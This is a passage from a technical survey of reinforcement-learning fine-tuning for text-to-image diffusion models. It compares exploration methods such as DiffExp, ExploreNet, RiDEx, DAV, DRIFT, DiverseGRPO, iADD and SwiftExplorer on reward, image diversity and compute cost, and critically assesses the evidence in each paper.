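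New human labels can reveal errors that disagreement does not. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to tune the instructions of a vision-language model, which then preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they added its score to a preference reward, realism on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

Correcting known errors can also lead to new ones. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) examined 205 failures of a generator trained on several rewards and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled text that nobody requested and replaced requested art styles with cinematic photorealism. A further run added a reward that penalized these faults. On 1,000 test prompts, the earlier model clearly lost to the pretrained one 204 times, and the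 new model lost 234 times. Both models lost on only 92 of the same prompts.

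## Exploring by changing how images are sampled, with the reward left alone

Fine-tuning can only reinforce images that turn up during training. A trainer can change the way training images are sampled instead of adding a bonus to the reward. Image C from the earlier sections has a reward of 0.9, but the pretrained model makes it once in ten thousand attempts, so about nine in ten batches of 1,024 images contain no C. A sampler that made C a hundred times more common would put about ten copies in each batch.

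Neither the reward nor the KL penalty depends on which sampler produced the training images, so in principle changing the sampler leaves the optimal policy the same and affects only how quickly and reliably training reaches it.

### When the optimum moves anyway

The optimum stays the same only if the update accounts for the changed sampling. Let $q$ be image B's share of the model's own output and $b$ its share of the training images. Suppose the trainer measures rewards against their mean, calculates the KL penalty exactly and treats the training images as ordinary output. Training then settles where

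$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac19-\frac{0.1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{b(1-b)}{q(1-q)}$$

When $b=q$, the last fraction is 1 and B has its usual probability of 3.9% at $\beta=0.1$. If the sampler doubles B's share, so that $b=2q$, the fraction is almost 2 and B's probability falls to 1.5%, about the same as halving $\beta$ would give. B scores below the mean, so each extra copy lowers its probability further.

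Importance weights correct this by multiplying each image's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the sampler. Each B then counts half. For a denoising run, this ratio is a product over many steps and tens of thousands of numbers per step, so it can vary so much that a few images dominate the update.

### Noisy training, deterministic use

Many flow models are trained with one sampler and used with another, even without a special exploration method. Flow-GRPO needs random steps to explore, while users usually run the finished model with deterministic steps, which are faster and more stable. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, analyse the difference. They write both samplers as one equation:

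$$dY_t=\left(-f+\frac{1+\eta^2}{2}g^2s\right)dt+\eta\,g\,dW_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the partly denoised image, $f$ and $g$ come from the fixed noise schedule, and $W_t$ is random noise. The network supplies $s$, its estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable. The sampler is deterministic at $\eta=0$ and has the standard amount of noise at $\eta=1$.

The random term spreads the images out, while the part of the drift containing $\eta^2$ pulls them back towards probable ones. The two effects cancel when $s$ matches the distribution of noisy images at every step, as it does in an ideal pretrained model, and every $\eta$ then gives the same distribution. Fine-tuning rewards only the finished image, so $s$ may no longer match afterwards, and the model that is optimal for the noisy sampler may not be optimal for the deterministic one.

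Sheng and colleagues first calculate the gap in average reward exactly for a toy model. The data follow a one-dimensional bell curve centred on 0, the reward is highest at 1, and fine-tuning can only shift the samples. For denoising time $T$, the gap is at most about $1/(2T)$ under one common noise schedule and $e^{-T^2}/2$ under another. For general networks, they prove a bound proportional to the larger of $\eta$ and $\eta^2$ if the reward and the network's output change smoothly. The bound contains constants that nobody has measured for a real generator, so it does not show that the gap is small in practice.

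They then measured the gap while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with DDPO at $\eta=1.2$. The table shows how much higher the average score was with the noisy sampler than with the deterministic one.

| Score | Before training | Step 800 | Step 1,400 | Step 1,476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (trained) | 0.115 | 0.178 | 0.090 | 0.907 |
| ImageReward | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.564 |
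| Aesthetic | 0.162 | 0.072 | −0.010 | 0.685 |

The gaps existed before fine-tuning, presumably because a real sampler takes a limited number of steps and the network is imperfect. They nearly vanished for the two scores that training did not use, but narrowed only slightly for PickScore. All three gaps widened sharply when the reward collapsed at step 1,476. With FLUX.1 and a GRPO method that mixes random and deterministic steps, the gap shrank to about zero.

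More noise during training helped up to a point. After 200 steps of training on ImageReward, models trained at $\eta=1$, $1.2$ and $1.5$ scored 0.84, 0.92 and 0.77 with the deterministic sampler, compared with 0.32 before training. These scores are average rewards, and two samplers with the same average can still differ in variety. In the toy model, the means nearly agree even though the distributions differ.

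### Varying guidance and prompts

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DiffExp*, change two settings that image generators already have. One is classifier-free guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise both with the prompt, $\epsilon(x_t,c)$, and without it, $\epsilon(x_t)$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+w\,[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)]$$

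Raising $w$ gives cleaner images that fit the prompt better but vary less. DiffExp uses a very low $w$ at the start, when the composition forms, and then switches to the usual value of 5 or 7.5. Of the three switching points tested, the earliest, about a tenth of the way through the noise schedule, worked best. Later switches reduced image quality.

DiffExp also changes the prompt by picking a random word for each image and strengthening that word's numerical representation by up to 20%. Given "a dolphin riding a bike", Stable Diffusion 1.5 often leaves out the bike. In a test with this prompt, ordinary DDPO never found images with a bike and raised its reward only by changing the style. DiffExp sometimes emphasises "bike", so some of the images used for training contain one.

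Chae and colleagues added DiffExp to DDPO and to AlignProp, a gradient-based method similar to DRaFT. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names, and on PickScore with 135 prompts combining animals and activities. With DiffExp, each method reached the same reward using about 20% fewer images. DiffExp also gave higher scores on new animals and activities, and on ImageReward, which was not used in training. Each of DiffExp's two changes improved AlignProp on its own, and using both worked best.

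The paper also fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL on the aesthetic score, using only AlignProp. DiffExp again learned faster and reached a higher maximum score, but the paper shows this result only as a curve, without numbers. The evidence supports a modest gain in efficiency. It doesn't show that DiffExp produces a more varied generator, because the paper reports no diversity measure for any finished model.

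Weights that work well with low guidance early in sampling may not work well with the usual setting. DiffExp guards against this by stopping exploration after three-quarters of training, which leaves the last quarter to adapt the model to the ordinary sampler.

### Learning where to add noise

Flow-GRPO adds noise of the same scale to every element of the latent, the compressed form of the image that the model denoises. *ExploreNet* (Li, Han et al., 2026) trains a second network that sets the noise scale $s_j$ for each element $j$ before each step, based on the current latent, the step number and the prompt. The method standardises the network's outputs, clips them to between −1 and 1 and exponentiates them, so the scales range from 0.37 to 2.7. The standardisation prevents the network from raising all the scales together.

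The second network's reward is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical rewards, and Li and colleagues tested whether a larger spread helps. They generated 16 images per prompt and trained on eight. The score on GenEval2, which checks whether an image meets each requirement in its prompt, was 0.26 when they kept the eight whose rewards had the smallest spread, 0.39 when they kept a random eight, and 0.46 when they kept the eight with the greatest spread. Spread is an imperfect target, because noise that ruins half the images also increases it.

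After training, they discard the second network, so generating an image takes the same compute as before. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2, three times per method. The held-out score rose from 0.238 to 0.496 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.566 with ExploreNet. The ImageReward score, which neither method trained on, rose from 0.93 to 1.11 with Flow-GRPO and to 1.28 with ExploreNet. Human raters preferred ExploreNet's images to Flow-GRPO's 66% of the time, counting ties as half, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 74%. Each update took 1.25 times as long with ExploreNet, but it still led after equal training time.

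Single runs with other ways of exploring more give a less clear picture of why it works.

| Method | GenEval2 (trained) | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.498 | 0.692 | 1.12 |
| Uniform noise, same average variance as ExploreNet | 0.437 | 0.735 | 1.19 |
| Best-spread 24 of 48 images | 0.555 | 0.721 | 1.16 |
| ExploreNet | 0.567 | 0.745 | 1.26 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the noise matters more than its amount. This holds on GenEval2, where uniform extra noise made the result worse. But the same uniform noise accounts for about four-fifths of ExploreNet's gain on GenEval and half of its gain on ImageReward. The uniform control also increases the noise without the stronger pull needed to keep the pretrained distribution unchanged. Sheng and colleagues increased both together, and a control that did the same might have done better on GenEval2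 too.

ExploreNet can also move the optimum, because the generator's update treats the noise as uniform. Compared with the exact gradient, the update multiplies the reward signal for element $j$ by $s_j^2$, which ranges from 0.14 to 7.4, but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. The penalty is therefore relatively weak where ExploreNet explores most. GRPO's division by the reward spread partly offsets this effect.

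The learned scales tended to be larger in the latent channels that change the picture most, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 channels. In 86% of comparisons, raters found that ExploreNet changed the content and composition of the pretrained model's images more than Flow-GRPO did. This measures how far the new images are from the old ones, not how much the new images differ from each other.

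### Testing opposite changes

Random noise rarely tests a change that matters for the reward. If an image's latent has about 65,000 numbers, a random direction captures on average only 1/65,000 of the squared response that the best direction of the same length would give. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RiDEx*, therefore choose directions that should affect the reward, generate one image with a small change in such a direction and another with the opposite change, and compare their scores. Everything else about the two runs is identical. For a relative change of size $r$, the slope is

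$$d=\frac{R_+-R_-}{2r}$$

If the images score 0.62 and 0.58 with $r=0.1$, the slope is 0.2, and training moves the model's prediction at that step in the positive direction by an amount proportional to the slope. DiffusionNFT also uses both images. It adds noise back to finished images and trains the model towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones.

RiDEx has two versions. For a reward without a usable gradient, it explores two directions at the first denoising step, chosen around the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. For a differentiable reward, it follows the reward's gradient at the ninth of ten steps. In tests on 256 half-finished images, a small change along the HPSv2 gradient raised the HPSv2 score of every image, by about 1.5 points on average (with scores multiplied by 100). The prompt-based direction raised the average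 by less than 0.1 points.

The next table shows the highest score each method reached on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a separate training run for each reward. ReFL is another method that uses the reward's gradient. The last two rows show how many GPU-hours DiffusionNFT took to reach its best score and how many RiDEx took to match that score.

| | GenEval | Legible text | HPSv2 × 100 | PickScore |
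|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.950 | 0.920 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| ReFL | – | – | 35.8 | 23.9 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.950 | 0.929 | 34.3 | 22.6 |
| RiDEx | 0.973 | 0.968 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| Hours, DiffusionNFT | 31.4 | 16.4 | 114.6 | 222.5 |
| Hours, RiDEx | 12.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

The speedups for the first two rewards, 2.6 and 2 times, are the fairer measure of exploration because neither method has a reward gradient there. RiDEx was 29 times faster on PickScore, but the target of 22.6 is low, since Flow-GRPO and ReFL both ended well above it. RiDEx also used the gradient for this reward, while DiffusionNFT did not. ReFL would be the natural comparison, but Yan and colleagues give no training time for it.

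They also list ExploreNet, with a PickScore of 22.12 and an HPSv2 of 30.18. These figures appear to come from a model trained on GenEval2, not on either preference reward. Li and colleagues report a PickScore of 0.8509 for one such run, which becomes 22.12 when multiplied by 26, the factor by which the two papers' scales differ. The comparison therefore does not show which method explores better.

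Most of RiDEx's advantage on HPSv2 seems to come from the images that the directed changes add to the training set. In an ablation where RiDEx generated and scored the paired images but did not use the slopes, its HPSv2 score averaged 37.0 over training, already above DiffusionNFT's best. Using the slopes raised the average to 37.8.

The gradient version explores only nearby images. A change of 0.5% at the ninth of ten steps can improve details, but it is very unlikely to turn a typical picture into C if C has a different composition. The gradient version also follows the reward model's errors as readily as real improvements. The main results include no measure of diversity.

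### Searching first, then imitating

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAV, a method that alternates between two stages. The first uses a more compute-intensive sampler to find good images, and the second trains the generator to make them without that sampler.

In the search stage, the sampler shifts each denoising step along the reward's gradient, if there is one, and draws four candidates for the next noisy image. It predicts the finished image from each candidate, scores the prediction and picks a candidate at random, favouring high scores. Early predictions are unreliable, so the reward counts for less at early steps, as in SQDF. The search also corrects for the shift, so that its output approximates

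$$p_{\text{target}}(x)\propto p_k(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the current model and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$.

In the training stage, the model learns to assign high probability to the denoising runs from the search. This minimises the KL divergence between the model and the target in the opposite direction to the usual objective. The loss is large if the model gives very low probability to some kind of image in the search results, which should help it keep several kinds. However, if the network can represent the target exactly, both directions have the same optimum.

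The target narrows with every round because each search starts from the latest model. The reward's effect accumulates, just as it does when a trainer keeps replacing the pretrained model in the KL penalty with the latest one. DAV makes only one update per round, which slows the narrowing, but its objective does not stop it. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

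Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal prompts, three times per method. They measured diversity as the mean LPIPS distance between images.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
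| Search only, no fine-tuning (DAS) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAV beat DDPO and DRaFT on all three measures, but lost 18% of the pretrained model's diversity. The distances in the table are between images from all prompts together, so they include differences between prompts, such as a cat and a horse. DAV also did better in the curves for images of the same prompt. DAV-KL had higher diversity but lost most of DAV's reward advantage over DDPO.

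The aesthetic score did not rise when the researchers replaced the search with reweighting of the model's ordinary images. Searching only with the original pretrained model, without updating the search as training progressed, also failed. Training took 14 hours on eight RTX 3090 graphics cards.

DAS, a separate search method, matched DRaFT's aesthetic score without any measured loss of diversity. DAS has to repeat its search for every image a user requests, while DAV does its search during training. A user who also searches with the fine-tuned DAV model gets an aesthetic score of 9.18 at the same diversity of 0.53.

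### What sampling and bonuses can each do

Better sampling can prevent the part of diversity collapse that comes from missing data. In the earlier example, B had fallen below its optimal share and most groups contained no B. A sampler that makes B more common in training, combined with correct importance weights, lets B recover to its optimal share more reliably, but the objective would not push it any higher.

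A sampler that finds C can even speed up the collapse. With a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy makes almost nothing but C, and finding C earlier lets training approach that policy sooner. A distance bonus with a large enough weight would keep several kinds of image in the optimal mixture, but it can only reward kinds that turn up during training. The two approaches can therefore be combined, as in DRIFT, which uses a distance bonus and also changes its prompts and choice of training images.

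An uncertainty bonus can also direct new ratings to images whose scores may be wrong. ExploreNet instead searches for differences in the existing scores, and RiDEx and DAV search for higher scores. If the reward model overestimates some kind of image, these methods may find and reinforce such images sooner than ordinary training would.

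## How the methods compare on alignment, diversity and cost

Most papers include a table in which the new method outperforms the others. Such a table is informative only if the methods reached similar rewards with similar compute, and if the diversity measure is not essentially the same as the training signal.

### What a fair comparison needs

Diversity usually falls as fine-tuning raises the reward, so a model can look more varied merely because it has trained less. DRIFT (Liu et al.) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a reward of 0.59 and a diversity of 0.38 when fine-tuned with plain GRPO, and 0.55 and 0.42 with a KL penalty. These two results don't show whether the penalty improved the trade-off or only slowed training. Finding out requires saving both models at several stages of training and comparing their diversity at the same reward. If one model has both higher reward and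 higher diversity, it is better and this comparison is unnecessary.

Diversity should be measured with a metric that training did not reward. DRIFT and DiverseGRPO both reward DreamSim distance, so an increase in it mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, and a gain in recall or the Vendi score is better evidence. A measure that uses CLIP features is only partly independent, because DreamSim combines features from CLIP and two other networks. The reward needs a similar check with a reward model that training did not use, because a generator can get a high PickScore by exploiting errors in PickScore.

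An average reward can hide a bad image. Three copies of image A and one of the garbled picture D have a mean reward of 0.475, not far below the 0.5 of four copies of B. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) point out that in any weighted sum of reward and diversity, high diversity can offset a poor image. They instead compare methods by the worst of four images at the same DreamSim distance. Their method, SatisDive, guides sampling without training, pushing low-scoring images towards a higher reward and high-scoring ones away from each other. The main comparison was with Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, which copies promising half-finished images and drops the others. At matched DreamSim distance, SatisDive raised the worst image's ImageReward score by up to 0.70 on the generator SANA-1.6B.

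The methods being compared also need the same computing resources and equally careful tuning. Tuning matters most for the KL penalty, because each weight gives a different trade-off. Liu and colleagues tested only one weight, 0.001, so their results do not show how well a stronger penalty would have done.

### Four kinds of cost

Reward queries take little compute when PickScore supplies the score, but they are expensive when a person does. SEIKO's limit of 15,360 applies only to these queries, not to the denoising steps in training, which AdaEnt cut by about 40%. DiffExp needed about 20% fewer images to reach the same reward, which saves both queries and steps. Training time also depends on the hardware and on how long the weight updates take.

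An exploration bonus doesn't change how long it takes to generate an image after training, because the fine-tuned model runs the same way as the original. Guidance during sampling needs no fine-tuning, but it makes each image take longer to generate.

The better choice between guidance and fine-tuning depends on how many images people will generate. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) took 7.43 GPU-hours to fine-tune a generator to a target score. If guidance added 30 seconds to each image on the same hardware, it would use more GPU time than this training after about 890 images. Guidance would therefore use less GPU time for a few dozen images, but a public service would save GPU time by fine-tuning.

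### DRIFT's benchmark

DRIFT ran all the rival methods itself. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and, separately, on HPSv2, then generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using the same random seeds for every model. The table shows the PickScore results, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. Nabla-GFlowNet uses the reward's gradient to learn a reward-weighted version of the pretrained distribution.

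| Model | Reward, SD 1.5 | DreamSim, SD 1.5 | Recall, SD 1.5 | Vendi, SD 1.5 | Reward, SD 3.5 | DreamSim, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 79.0 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 36.9 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 43.7 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 44.2 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 42.1 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
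| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 41.4 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 44.9 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

Every fine-tuned model is less diverse than the pretrained one. Among the fine-tuned models, DRIFT has the highest reward and the highest DreamSim distance on both generators, so its lead does not depend on where each run stopped. The headline percentage gains that Liu and colleagues report are average ratios between rows of this table and its HPSv2 counterpart. They describe these as gains at matched reward or matched diversity, but neither is matched in the tables. Matching would probably favour DRIFT more, because its model should be more diverse earlier in training.

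On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT's lead is smaller on measures that it did not train on. With PickScore as the reward, it led the other fine-tuned models by an average of 36% in DreamSim distance, 17% in recall and 9% in Vendi score. Nabla-GFlowNet almost matched DRIFT's recall and Vendi score, but at a far lower reward. With HPSv2 as the reward, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT, 48.7 against 45.9.

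Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does not follow this pattern. With PickScore, DRIFT's average lead was 15% in DreamSim distance but 81% in recall. The recall lead is so large partly because the other methods had very low recall, between 0.07 and 0.14, compared with 0.17 for DRIFT. With HPSv2, GRPO with a KL penalty had slightly higher recall than DRIFT, 0.090 against 0.088.

The Vendi scores reflect differences between prompts as well as variety within each prompt. A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of images in the set, so the pretrained model's score of 79 cannot come from 40 images of one prompt and must be based on images pooled from several prompts.

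DRIFT's images differ a good deal from each other, but they leave out most of the range that the pretrained model covered. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT kept 76% of the pretrained model's DreamSim distance, but its recall was only 30%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 73% and 17%.

Plain GRPO ended with a surprisingly low reward of 0.59 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while DRIFT reached 0.92. Plain GRPO has no penalty and maximises only the reward, so with enough successful training it should score at least as high as a method with a distance penalty. Better exploration may explain the gap, but so may shorter or poorly tuned baseline runs.

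A second evaluation with more prompts casts doubt on the size of DRIFT's lead in reward. On 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, its lead over the closest rival was 0.05, down from 0.27 in the first evaluation. DRIFT's reward rose only from 0.92 to 0.94, while DiverseGRPO's rose from 0.65 to 0.85 and Nabla-GFlowNet's from 0.56 to 0.89. The pretrained model's reward barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.30. DRIFT kept a clear lead in DreamSim distance, with 0.63 against 0.51 for DiverseGRPO. On 200 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its lead in DreamSim distance was small, with 0.459 against 0.449 for GARDO.

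Liu and colleagues report standard deviations, mostly small. But they list only one random seed, 42, for all four combinations of generator and reward, so the deviations probably describe repeated sampling or differences between prompts. A second training run could differ by more. The comparison also lacks a reward model that was not used in training, so part of DRIFT's high reward could come from exploiting PickScore's errors.

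### What DRIFT's parts contribute and cost

Besides its distance bonus, DRIFT selects its training images and adds noise to the prompt. To choose $G$ of $2G$ images, it sums each image's DreamSim distances to its $G-1$ nearest neighbours, then trains on the image with the smallest sum and that image's neighbours. Liu and colleagues call this reward-concentrated sampling, although the selection is based only on appearance. They found that groups chosen this way tend to have a higher mean reward and a smaller spread of rewards.

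The opposite rule, which keeps the images that are furthest apart, did worse. At matched reward, the concentrated groups gave 9% to 31% more diversity, depending on the measure. In the ExploreNet experiments, by contrast, training on the images with the greatest spread of rewards worked best. Those experiments selected images by reward instead of appearance, and they measured only scores on a prompt-matching test, not diversity. A wide spread may both speed up learning and make rare kinds of image disappear sooner.

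The prompt noise replaces the prompt's embedding $e$ at time $t$ with

$$\tilde e_t=\sqrt{w(t)}\,e+0.05\sqrt{1-w(t)}\,n$$

where $n$ is random noise. The weight $w$ is 0 at the start of denoising, rises steadily to 1, and stays there for the last 40% of the noise schedule. A rescaling step then restores the embedding's usual mean and spread. At the very start, the model therefore sees a random prompt. By the time $w$ is 0.5, the noise is only about 5% of the size of the signal if the embedding's entries are typically around 1. The noise thus acts mainly on the first few steps, much as DiffExp's low guidance does. Adding it during training increased diversity even when the finished model ran without it. Adding it only to the finished model had no noticeable effect.

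In the ablation described earlier, the distance bonus had the largest effect of any single part, except on the distance between CLIP features, where the bonus alone gave a gain of 29.1% and image selection alone gave 29.5%. If all the gains refer to the same GRPO baseline, adding the bonus to prompt noise and image selection raises DreamSim distance by a further 41%, CLIP distance by 43%, recall by 18% and the Vendi score by 17%.

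Image selection doubles the number of images that training denoises but adds no reward queries, because DRIFT scores only the selected half. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an epoch took 513 seconds instead of 401, an increase of 27.9%. Nearly all of the extra time went on generating the additional images and computing their features, while choosing among them took about 0.01 seconds. Image selection does not slow down the finished model.

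Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra images alone explain the benefit by generating 16 candidates per prompt in two runs, training on all 16 in one and on the selected eight in the other. Selection gave a higher reward (0.73 against 0.54), a higher DreamSim distance (0.58 against 0.47) and a slightly higher recall (0.40 against 0.36). The run that trained on all 16 also needed twice as many reward queries.

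### DiverseGRPO's cluster bonus

DiverseGRPO, by a different team of Liu and colleagues, pays for belonging to a small group of similar images. It measures the DreamSim distance between all images for a prompt and sorts the images into clusters. An image in a cluster of $n_k$ out of $N$ images then gets the reward

$$r_i+0.7\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

In the group of nine As and one B, the weighted bonus is 0.74 for each A and 2.21 for B. The totals are 1.34 for each A and 2.71 for B, so training now makes B more common. If there is no KL penalty and the groups are large enough to reflect the true shares, the totals become equal when B makes up about 45% of the images.

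The bonus grows without limit as a cluster gets rarer, so it also keeps bad images from disappearing. If D forms its own cluster next to A and B, reward plus bonus is equal across the clusters when D makes up 20% of the images, even though D's reward is only 0.1. DiverseGRPO's penalty on early denoising steps may keep such images rare if the pretrained model seldom makes them.

The bonus also looks very large compared with the rewards in the paper. Fine-tuning typically raises PickScore by only a few hundredths on the paper's scale, but in a group that splits three to one between clusters, the weighted bonuses differ by 0.59. If the code follows the formula, the size of an image's cluster counts for much more than its score.

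Quality nevertheless did not fall in the experiments. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, DiverseGRPO had a DreamSim distance of 0.152, against 0.128 for Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. Its ImageReward score, which training did not use, was also higher, at 1.40 against 1.37. On FLUX.1-dev, DreamSim distance was 0.158 against 0.138, again with slightly better quality scores. The results table has no row for the pretrained models, so it does not show how much of their variety DiverseGRPO preserved.

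### iADD: searching during training

iADD has no exploration bonus. It combines a search for good training images with a schedule for which denoising steps to train. Each run splits into four at the fifth of 20 steps. After steps 8, 12 and 16, the method predicts the finished images, scores them, and copies promising runs in place of weaker ones, as FK steering does. A run's chance of being copied is proportional to $\exp(2m)$, where $m$ is its highest predicted score so far.

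This selection weakly favors runs with higher CLIP scores. If the scores enter the formula unscaled, a run with a score of 0.40 is only about 10% more likely to be copied than one with 0.35. Raising the formula's multiplier from 2 to 10 would increase that difference to about 65%, and diversity fell when the researchers made this change.

The schedule trains five of the 20 steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. Neupane and colleagues argue that changing an early step affects the finished image more than changing a late one, so training needs to alter fewer steps to gain the same reward. The unchanged steps help preserve the pretrained model's variety. In their ablation, training any five steps kept more diversity than training all 20 at a comparable reward, and choosing steps from the whole run worked better than using only late ones.

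They also measured how much denoising shrinks a small region of starting noise. A model that shrinks it less produces more varied images from different noise. Training a few steps left the logarithm of the region's volume 1,605 higher, with a standard error of 437. Spread over the latent's 16,384 dimensions, this makes the region about 10% wider in each.

The main experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on CLIP score. B²-DiffuRL extends DDPO by branching the denoising runs and training the late steps first. At each method's best compromise between reward and diversity, the CLIP score was 0.342 for DDPO, 0.345 for B²-DiffuRL and 0.355 for iADD. On the curves of diversity against reward, iADD had the highest CLIP score of the three at any given level of diversity. The next table compares iADD with two GRPO methods on prompts such as "a cat washing dishes", and its last column gives the area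 under each method's curve.

| Method | CLIP score | Inception Score | LPIPS within a prompt | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 | 39.3 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 1.292 | 0.745 | 43.7 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 | 83.7 |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 | 73.3 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. BranchGRPO has a higher Inception Score than DanceGRPO but a lower LPIPS distance. iADD has the largest area, while iADD combined with GRPO has the highest reward and the highest LPIPS distance. The Inception Score here pools 1,080 images from 45 prompts, so it partly reflects differences between prompts. It is also computed by treating the entries of a CLIP embedding as object-class probabilities. LPIPS compares 24 images of the same prompt and is the better measure of diversity collapse, but the four methods have similar LPIPS distances.

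Another test compared the methods with a KL penalty in each. At a fixed Inception Score of 1.285, the CLIP score was 0.358 for DPOK, 0.365 for B²-DiffuRL and 0.380 for iADD. At a fixed CLIP score of 0.38, iADD also had the highest Inception Score.

This advantage requires much more computation. DDPO reached a CLIP score of 0.388 in 2.55 GPU-hours, B²-DiffuRL in 3.42 and iADD in 7.43. Repeated predictions and scoring account for most of iADD's extra time. The schedule does not add to it, since using the schedule with DDPO reduced the time slightly, to 2.46 GPU-hours. The paper gives no training times for DanceGRPO or BranchGRPO.

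### SwiftExplorer: exploring while making each image

*SwiftExplorer* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with AdaEnt, adds exploration to methods that guide a generator without fine-tuning it. At a denoising step, it makes two copies of the noisy image with different random changes, moves each along the reward's gradient and keeps the one with the higher predicted score. If the score improved, the next step reuses the same change. Otherwise, it draws new ones.

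Like AdaEnt, the method uses a small classifier to estimate how much noise remains, but it trains the classifier once, in advance. It explores less as the noise disappears, and stops guiding the image once it is clean and the score has nearly stopped rising.

The main test added SwiftExplorer to an existing guidance method, DyMO, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward. Compared with 12 baselines, including the plain generator, SwiftExplorer ranked first or second on 12 of 13 metrics. Four of the metrics are overlapping preference scores, so this count overstates the independent evidence. The table shows a selection of the results.

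| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | LPIPS | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 20.48 | 0.18 | 0.654 | 23.8 |
| DDPO | 21.79 | 0.20 | 0.629 | 20.0 |
| DRaFT | 22.52 | 0.78 | 0.572 | 20.1 |
| FK steering | 22.56 | 0.54 | 0.650 | 23.8 |
| DyMO | 22.79 | 0.71 | 0.627 | 21.0 |
| DyMO with SwiftExplorer | 22.91 | 0.81 | 0.654 | 23.7 |

SwiftExplorer reached the highest PickScore with almost no loss of measured diversity. In the ablation, random changes alone raised DyMO's LPIPS distance from 0.627 to 0.659 but lowered its PickScore from 22.79 to 22.12. Discarding guidance that did not improve the score brought PickScore back above 22.79.

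The generation time was 44.92 for DyMO and 37.28 for the full method, which is 17% less (the ablation table gives no unit). Trying several random changes at every step and limiting how far they could move the image raised the time to 67.08, but reusing successful changes and stopping early brought it below DyMO's. Plain sampling is still the fastest because it calculates no rewards.

Results on newer generators were mixed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore rose from 21.90 to 23.93 and LPIPS stayed about the same. On Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore rose from 21.62 to 22.57, but LPIPS fell from 0.645 to 0.614, which was lower than with ordinary gradient guidance.

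### What the studies measured and left out

| Method | Generators | Diversity measures | Checks on the trained reward | Costs reported | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3.5 Medium | DreamSim (also trained on), CLIP distance, recall, Vendi | none | time per epoch with and without selection | unseen reward models, human ratings, rivals' training times |
| DiverseGRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | DreamSim (also trained on), closeness to the pretrained model's images | ImageReward, CLIP, UnifiedReward | none in the main experiments | pretrained scores, a KL baseline, human ratings |
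| iADD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Inception Score, LPIPS within a prompt | human ratings | GPU-hours to a set reward | larger generators, times for the GRPO rivals |
| SwiftExplorer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5, including XL | LPIPS, Inception Score, spread of CLIP features | ImageReward, HPSv2, human ratings | time per image | GRPO methods as rivals |

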